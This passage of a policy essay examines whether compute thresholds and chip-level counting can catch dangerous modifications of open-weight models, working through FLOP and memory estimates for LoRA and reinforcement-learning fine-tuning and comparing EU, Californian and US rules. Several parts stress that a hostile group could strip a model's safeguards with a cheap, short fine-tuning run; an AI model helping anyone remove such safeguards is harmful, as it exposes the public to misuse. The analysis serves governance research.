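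Such measures depend on the developer's cooperation, or on a government that can compel it. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The following month, the American company Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. An American rule on pre-release testing would not have applied to this model. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models of its own a national priority, so that it doesn't leave open models to China. That might improve the models most people use, but a malicious group can still choose the least safe one available.

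Others worry more about restricting the release of model weights than about the release itself. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, and the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* defends them as a tool for activists opposing authoritarian governments. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

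### Duties, policing and defences

Goemans and colleagues would give some responsibility to companies that build products on other developers' models. Most such products don't need special rules. But a company that turns an ordinary model into a far more capable hacking or coding agent is better placed than the original developer to test the result and add safeguards.

Cloud companies could watch for dangerous content and unusual patterns of computing. Neither signal is convincing alone, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that the two together could justify inspecting a customer's records, unless the activity fits a verified customer's normal business. They admit that nobody has investigated in depth whether this would be legal, affordable or technically possible. Monitoring by cloud companies also wouldn't reach a group that does everything on its own server.

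Against that group, police and intelligence agencies have an advantage over a chip because they can learn about the people involved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers as ways to catch misuse too small for governed chips to detect. The same sources could help investigators tell an attacker from a defender, which the computation alone doesn't reveal.

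The remaining option is to make attacks harder to carry out. Even with a model's answers, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting the process themselves. Toner adds disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. These measures help whether the attacker used a fine-tuned model, an unaltered one or a textbook. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want to reward people who report flaws and to provide AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies.

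Defence won't always win, even with better AI. Puri notes that designing and releasing a pathogen may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, and that many organisations can't afford existing protections. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that preparation should "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI. The same people can support both. Heim and Anderljung, who helped write the main case for compute governance, also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early argument for adapting society to AI as its spread becomes harder to control.

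Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little of this work. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They admit that the US federal government isn't known for handling any of these well.

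## How much computation a model change takes

A short calculation explains most of the difference in computation between one model change and another. Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation because the model has to produce much of its own training data.

### Six operations per weight per token

Software splits text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A dense model uses every weight on every token. To compute an output from a token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP per weight.

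Training then works backwards from the error. The chip calculates how the error depends on each weight, which gives the slope in the update formula. It also calculates how the error depends on the numbers that entered each layer of the network, so that it can pass the error back to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes another two FLOP per weight. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data:

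total FLOP ≈ 2ND (forward) + 4ND (backward) = 6ND

Researchers often use this rule instead of timing the computation. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), for instance, uses it to estimate the GPU-hours behind its experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that compares tokens with one another, which can matter for long texts. But estimates of this general kind come close to what developers report. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

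For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 500 years to do this computation.

Fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, because N is the same but D is 1.5 million times smaller. The same chip is fast enough to do this in about three hours, but it doesn't have enough memory.

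### What LoRA saves

A network stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + γBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The product of B and A is the same size as W. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 262,144, or 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

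Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, works out the saving in computation. For a matrix with n rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes n² multiply-and-add steps forward and 2n² backward for each token. LoRA doesn't need the slope for each weight in W, because W isn't going to change, so it skips n² of these steps. It can't skip the rest of the backward pass, since the error has to travel back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The small matrices add 6nr steps, where r is the rank:

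LoRA: 2n² + 6nr steps; full fine-tuning: 3n² steps

With 8,192 rows and a rank of 16, LoRA takes 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. The total is therefore about 4ND, and the 10-million-token job falls to 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or just under two hours on the H100. Recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, a common way to save memory, would bring the time back to nearly three hours.

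The saving in memory affects who can fine-tune a model, while an hour's difference hardly does. Full fine-tuning has to store the weights and, for each weight, a gradient and usually two running averages that steady the updates. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. At this rate, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a full eight-chip server, with 640, is too small.

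LoRA needs slopes and averages only for the adapter. The chip still reads the original weights but never updates them, so they can be stored less precisely. Dettmers and colleagues rounded each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits instead of 16 bits, and expanded the weights again when the chip needed them. They kept the adapter at higher precision. With the 65-billion-parameter model now below 48 gigabytes, they trained it on a single professional GPU in 24 hours. A 33-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours on one consumer GPU.

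The adapter takes up almost no memory. When Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, the rounded weights filled about five gigabytes and the adapter 26 megabytes. Shrinking the adapter further therefore does little to help fit a bigger model on the same chip.

*FinLoRA* (2024) measured memory use for newer models, including 42.8 gigabytes for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so the two-hour job fits easily on one H100. The eight-billion-parameter version needed 30.9 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 8.3 with four-bit weights, and many gaming cards have enough memory for the latter. Training it on the same 10 million tokens would take 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which a card with an eighth of the H100's sustained speed would finish in under two hours.

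### When memory is the limit

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Computation depends on the number of weights in use, so N in the formula is 32 billion. A LoRA run on 10 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than half as much as for the 70-billion-parameter dense model. But any of the experts may be used for the next token, so the hardware has to keep all of them readily accessible. Even at four bits each, the weights take up 520 gigabytes, nearly seven H100s' worth of memory, before training starts.

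| Model | LoRA on 10 million tokens | Four-bit weights | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP | 4 GB | One gaming card | 1.8 hours |
| Dense, 70 billion | 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 35 GB | One H100 | 1.9 hours |
| Mixture of experts, 1.04 trillion (32 billion in use) | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP | 520 GB | Eight H100s | 7 minutes |

The seven-minute estimate assumes that all eight chips sustain 40% of their peak, which is optimistic for such a model. Even a run ten times as long would take little more than an hour. The owner of one server could therefore adapt a model with a trillion weights, but somebody with a single H100 would have trouble loading it. Software can move data into the computer's ordinary memory when the chip's memory is full, but doing this with most of a model is very slow. Full fine-tuning at 12 bytes per weight would need about 12.5 terabytes of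 memory, or 20 eight-chip servers.

A rule that counts only FLOP would rank the trillion-parameter model below the 70-billion-parameter one, even though changing the larger model takes much more equipment. This partly supports Barnett's suggestion of limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters. But a memory limit would have to be very low to stop the other two jobs.

### Whether an adapter is good enough

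These savings would matter less if LoRA produced noticeably worse models. Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters of every size from rank 1 to rank 512. It tried a range of learning rates for each setting, because a badly chosen rate could make either method look bad. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so reusing the settings from full fine-tuning would have made LoRA look worse than it is.

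On example-answer datasets of a size common in post-training, the larger adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. The smaller ones matched it at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule for supervised training (training on example answers) that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the answers have tokens. *FinLoRA*'s rank-8 adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model had 22 million parameters, enough by that rule for the 10-million-token job.

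LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when the software processed many examples together before each update, and a higher rank didn't help. This matters more to a large developer, who uses big batches to spread work over many chips, than to someone with one server. LoRA also did worse when the experimenters attached it only to the attention layers, as early users often did. And it does worse on very large datasets, so it isn't a low-computation substitute for pre-training.

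Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results because it offers LoRA fine-tuning as a service, but others have found much the same. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, reports that a rank-1 adapter on a three-billion-parameter model followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, while using much less memory. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, tested LoRA on writing up medical consultations, a task close to the one in the earlier hospital example. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it.

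### Why reinforcement learning needs so few parameters

Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank 1 adapter, the smallest possible, matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where models earned a reward for a correct answer. In a larger experiment with Qwen3, the adapted model and the fully fine-tuned one developed the same behaviours, such as checking their work and going back to try another approach.

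The lab explains this by counting information. In this kind of training, the model writes a whole solution and then receives one score. If the score is simply right or wrong, it carries at most one bit of information, however long the solution is. The text of the solution can't reveal anything more about what earns a reward, because the model wrote it before receiving the score. In one experiment, the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each:

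10,000 problems × 32 attempts × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store around two bits in each parameter, so even the smallest adapter had far more capacity than the training required. Supervised training supplies much more information, around one bit per token of each example answer.

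The lab applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. The one-bit limit applies only to methods that give a single score at the end.

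In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated fixed random matrices and trained only the numbers that determined how to mix them. Training 13 of these numbers, totaling 26 bytes, raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school-level word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

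The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the method's effect. In another comparison in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on those word problems before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The average over six mathematics tests, a more informative measure, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights could change. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, and suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. If so, the training partly drew on abilities the model already had.

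Tiny adapters, even one of 26 bytes, are easy to store and send, but they take almost as much computation to train as ordinary ones. In the formula for LoRA, shrinking the adapter reduces only the 6nr term, so the computation never falls below two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The model also still has to generate all its practice solutions.

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the lowest prices. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two NVIDIA L40S GPUs, which rented for about a dollar an hour each. Their best model cost $8 to train and $1 to test. It averaged 50.6% on six tests of mathematics and science, compared with 41.2% for the model they started from. Other researchers had trained all the weights of the same starting model on the same data, and their model scored 41.6%.

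The $9 covers only the best version. All the experiments together cost $526, still a small sum. Wang and colleagues emphasise one of the six tests, on which the score rose from 23% to 43%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is six more correct answers. They also started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger one. They think their training mainly taught the model to present its reasoning in a form that earned rewards, and that LoRA left the rest of its knowledge unchanged.

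Researchers don't yet know how far these results extend. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) describes LoRA as matching full fine-tuning in "certain cases" of reinforcement learning, where LoRA's behaviour is less well understood than in supervised training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where software can easily check the answer.

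### Paying for the practice

Supervised fine-tuning uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts, often many for each problem. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. In theory, this is only a third more than supervised training takes.

In practice the gap is much bigger, because chips generate long texts inefficiently. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights from memory for each new token and sits idle much of the time. Generating many texts together helps, but only up to a point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20%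 in reinforcement learning.

The best public accounts concern Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how much computation each stage of training took. The 32-billion-parameter model has an instruction-following version and one that reasons at length before answering. After the stages they shared, the instruction-following version took about 7,100 GPU-hours and the reasoning version nearly 97,000. Almost all the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

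Writing those attempts took 87% of the energy used in the reasoning version's own post-training. Writing them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the chips that updated the weights were idle for about 75% of the time. LoRA could have freed some of those chips for other work but would have done little to shorten the run. Morrison and colleagues note that the writing stage works like ordinary large-scale inference.

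The same figures also show that a FLOP count can greatly understate the chip time a run takes. The reasoning model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts. At 8N per token, that is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3,300 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak. The actual run took nearly 30 times as many. The formula omits attention and any attempts that the software discarded, but the gap suggests that the chips achieved only one or two per cent of their peak. A regulator who counted GPU-hours would therefore see a much larger run than one who counted FLOP by the usual formula.

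Smaller projects also tend to use far more computation for reinforcement learning than for supervised training. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about measurements over time, such as heart recordings. Its developers trained an adapter on example answers and then used reinforcement learning on the whole model. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that was trained in the same two ways, but without an adapter.

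| Training run | Model size | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection*, supervised with LoRA | 4 billion | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning with LoRA, best version | 1.5 billion | About 8 |
| *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection*, reinforcement learning | 4 billion | 92 to 108 |
| *Glasseek*, supervised | 9 billion | 240 |
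| *Glasseek*, 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 9 billion | 1,536 |
| Morrison and colleagues, Olmo 3 reasoning version | 32 billion | 97,000 |

The chips differ, so these figures give only a rough comparison. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always take more computation than supervised training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,000 GPU-hours of supervised training and 763 of reinforcement learning for the released model. The amount of computation reinforcement learning takes depends on how many attempts the developer has the model make and how long they are.

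Larger models need large clusters even for a brief run. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 took 512 AI chips about 50 minutes. At that rate, a 100-step run like the one in *Glasseek* would take about 43,000 chip-hours.

### Post-training at the frontier

In early 2025, reinforcement learning was still a small addition to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training computation. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, the resulting change might fit in a small adapter, but making it took as much chip time as 100 H100-class chips provide in about six weeks.

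The leading companies then quickly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got its improvements for 18 months from post-training. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less total training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training but couldn't yet expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5's training.

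Khatri and colleagues also studied what the extra computation buys. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including a single run of 100,000 on a model with only eight billion parameters, and found that progress followed an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = greatest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer who uses ten times C_mid gets 91% of the possible gain. Using much more on the same model and problems would add little. But a different training method or a larger model can raise the ceiling.

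By 2026, at least one company appears to have used more computation to change an open-weight model than the original developer used to make it. Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly computer code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the training. If he meant computation, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For a base model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, like DeepSeek-V3, the same ratio would mean a change of about 10^25 FLOP.

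Cursor went further two months later with Composer 2.5, which started from the same open weights. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total computation at 85%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and a single attempt at a task could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor had to keep finding harder tasks because the model learned to solve most of the existing ones.

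Cursor also added written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong, because a single score for such a long attempt gives little indication of which step to change. The hints supply more information than a single score, so the argument for tiny adapters may not apply to this kind of training.

A change on this scale is hard to make in private. Kimi said in a public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through Fireworks, which hosts reinforcement learning and inference for others.

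Counting only the final run also leaves out most of the computation the first developer uses. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours for training Olmo 3 went on experiments, failed runs and other development work. For reinforcement learning the share was 91–93%, so each GPU-hour of the final run came with at least ten of development work. Later developers can skip much of this work if the first developer publishes its settings. Wang and colleagues reused other projects' settings to avoid searching for their own.

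They may be able to skip the reinforcement learning as well. A model can learn from another model's successful attempts through ordinary supervised training. The model that Wang and colleagues started from had learned to reason this way, and they also cite an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model improved after fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked solutions. If each solution were 10,000 tokens long, the average for Olmo 3's attempts, the 1,000 solutions would total 10 million tokens. Fine-tuning a model of this size on that many tokens with LoRA would take less than an hour on one H100.

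## Whether a compute threshold can catch the changes that matter

A chip that counts operations can enforce a limit on computation, but it can enforce a ban on dangerous changes only if someone first specifies how much computation such changes take. A threshold like this is most plausible for changes that make a model more capable in general, since these usually take a lot of training. It is much less plausible for changes that redirect abilities the model already has or release ones its developer tried to suppress.

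### Changes that add ability

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a loophole that could let a developer build a powerful model without the legal duties that come with one. The developer trains a model with less compute than the legal threshold, then fine-tunes it on general data until it is about as good as a larger model would have been. Neither run crosses the threshold alone, and the 2023 US executive order didn't make clear whether to add their compute together.

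They don't want regulators to count all fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many to track. So they look for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model.

Their measure is test loss, the model's average error on text it hasn't seen. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, which means that a fall of 2% is probably a real improvement. They then use a formula for how loss falls as training grows:

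loss ∝ computation^(−0.15)

computation needed for 2% less loss = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

The 2% improvement therefore takes 14.4% more computation. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up and propose counting fine-tuning towards the legal threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

Their summary presents the 2% as a gain from fine-tuning, but they didn't fine-tune any models to get it. They used a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which studied pre-training. The formula applies when developers enlarge the model and its dataset together, whereas fine-tuning normally leaves the model the same size. A small change in average loss is also a poor guide to whether a model has become much better at one thing, such as mathematics or hacking.

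Some of the paper's own evidence suggests a lower figure. The paper plots three families of fine-tuned models, including one trained on mathematics, that improved substantially on some tests with less than 10% extra computation. A footnote quotes a report that another training method can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% extra computation.

More recent work on reinforcement learning also makes 15% look too high. Khatri and colleagues' figures put the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero at only 3.75% of the chip time used for pre-training, and it probably took an even smaller fraction of the FLOP. It isn't clear how much of the reasoning ability was new and how much was already in the original model, but the distinction hardly matters to a regulator if people couldn't get the same results before the training.

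Crossing the 15% line also wouldn't trigger any duties by itself, because the combined total would still have to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that their rule would make the American threshold cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but 15% more training takes such a model to only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The order has been revoked, so the rule no longer has a federal threshold to amend.

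Developers can also add ability with little computation through distillation, the training of a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods can reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten, though the savings in their examples vary widely. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold. This is sensible where the developer discloses the teacher, but counting a chip's operations does not reveal where the training text came from.

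### Changes that release ability

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards with very little computation. A limit on computation can therefore catch less dangerous changes before more dangerous ones. The hospital from the earlier example might fine-tune on several years of doctors' notes, while the hostile group needs a much shorter run, so regulators lowering the limit would catch the hospital first.

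Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot and applies the criticism to the European Union's rules in particular.

### Where the rules draw the line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal "provider" of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

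The rule is really a comparison of amounts of data. Full training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, and the number of weights is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

(6 × weights × new tokens) / (6 × weights × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

A company that fully fine-tuned a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need to use more than five trillion new tokens to exceed the threshold. The LoRA job in the previous section used 10 million. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, and it wanted to treat people who modify large and small models equally.

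If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The fixed limit can be much stricter than the one-third rule. The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24, which is 63 times the fixed limit that would apply.

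The one-third limit doesn't apply to the original developer. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, any later training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Other modifiers have duties only for their own changes, such as documenting them and summarising the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

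Removing a model's safeguards could significantly change its systemic risk, so it might meet the Commission's general test even if it used far less compute than the numerical test requires. Because the number is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a small change as a new model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold. A provider must also put a model on the market, so the hostile group would probably fall outside the definition if it kept its version to itself.

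A regulator could instead measure how the modification changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes how a regulator could compare the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or fall back on proxies such as computation and data. Direct comparison could detect a short training run with large effects, but someone would have to hand over the modified model for testing.

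The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. EU legislators amended the AI Act in May 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Enforcement against model providers still began in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

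California's SB 53 uses an absolute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It took effect in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a large training run into stages. But the threshold does little to identify small changes, because a small change can move a model across it only if the model was already just below.

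Cursor's Composer 2 shows how much the European and Californian limits differ. Cursor's changes to the base model apparently took about three times the computation used to train it, far above the European limit of one third. Yet if the base model took about as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, the total for training and changes would be only about an eighth of California's limit. When the Commission wrote its guidelines, it described the European limit as mainly forward-looking and expected few modifications to exceed it at first, but at least one company seems to have done so within a year.

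California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered a modified model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, but only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. A model with smaller modifications would have been a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies. An earlier version of the bill counted removing safeguards as a form of "post-training modification", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

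Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He then signed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold.

The US Commerce Department's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have required licences to export closed model weights to many countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, so it would not have controlled people who download and modify open models. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

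The table compares these limits with the earlier LoRA job, which took 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model. It also includes the level at which MIRI's proposed agreement would require approval.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Multiple of the LoRA job | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, approval required | 10^22 | 3,600 | Proposal |
| EU guidelines, original computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 12,000 | In use, not binding |
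| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% of the original | 9.5 × 10^23 | 340,000 | Proposal |
| EU guidelines, one-third of the original | 2.1 × 10^24 | 750,000 | In use, not binding |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | 11 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, all training combined | 10^26 | 36 million | In force |
| US diffusion rule, closed weights | 10^26 | 36 million | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The differences between these limits matter to a company like Cursor, but not to someone running the LoRA job, who could repeat it thousands of times before reaching even the lowest limit.

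The existing rules also depend on developers to report their own compute totals. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on whether those totals are accurate, or whether a developer has avoided a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation. California's SB 53 at least includes "external verifiability" among the factors for determining who and what it covers, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

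Chips could eventually supply the missing check for an absolute limit, if the chips used in a run could combine their counts of operations. The EU's relative limit would be harder to build into a chip because it also requires identifying the model being changed and how much computation went into the original. A chip's count of its own operations can't provide that information.

### What a threshold is for

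Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that they weren't designed to catch a two-hour fine-tuning job. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It picks out the few models that might be dangerous enough to need testing, while small companies and university researchers stay well below the limit. They acknowledge that computation doesn't track every risk and isn't a precise measure of harm.

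On this view, a regulator should deal with removable safeguards just before the original developer releases the model. EU law partly supports this. The European Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category, and the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to that category. So the developer of a very capable open-weight model must assess the model's risks even if it refuses every harmful request in testing.

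I would put more weight on this reply if thresholds reliably found the powerful models.

Training DeepSeek-V3 and then turning it into R1-Zero with reinforcement learning took less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in total, yet R1-Zero's successor, R1, was among the most prominent models of 2025. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, however much compute it took to train. This power can cover some models that the threshold misses, but it relies on officials' judgement, which a chip can't apply.

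The reply also doesn't help with weights that are already public. Developers who put models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and compliance won't bring back copies already downloaded. Gomes points out that other laws may apply to what people do with those copies. For example, a company that deploys a modified model can face product liability in the EU however little computation the change took. Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful, but it is unlikely to deter the hostile group.

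### Lowering the limit

A lower limit would catch more of the changes that add ability. If the EU lowered its limit from one-third of the original model's training compute to 1%, it would still exempt most fine-tuning, based on the typical compute figures that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, and it might catch a run like R1-Zero's. Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP would make that more likely, because reinforcement learning uses many more chip-hours than its FLOP count suggests. A regulator would then have to adjust for the speed of different chips.

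The same reform would barely help with small changes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1% of the original computation is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 22,500 times what the LoRA job used. Even a limit of 0.01% would be 225 times too high. To catch the job, regulators would have to set the limit at about 0.00004%, and the hostile group might need even less compute than that.

At that level, nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model would have to report it. Suppose one in a thousand of the 80,000 modified Llama models was made for a harmful purpose. A regulator who flagged them all would have 80 harmful models and 79,920 false alarms, and could not use the computation to tell which were which. This assumes that the makers of the 80 would report their work.

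Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the main threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by the following April, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, but the Commission hadn't committed to a change. A higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on the largest new models, but it would also miss more of the powerful ones that take less computation.

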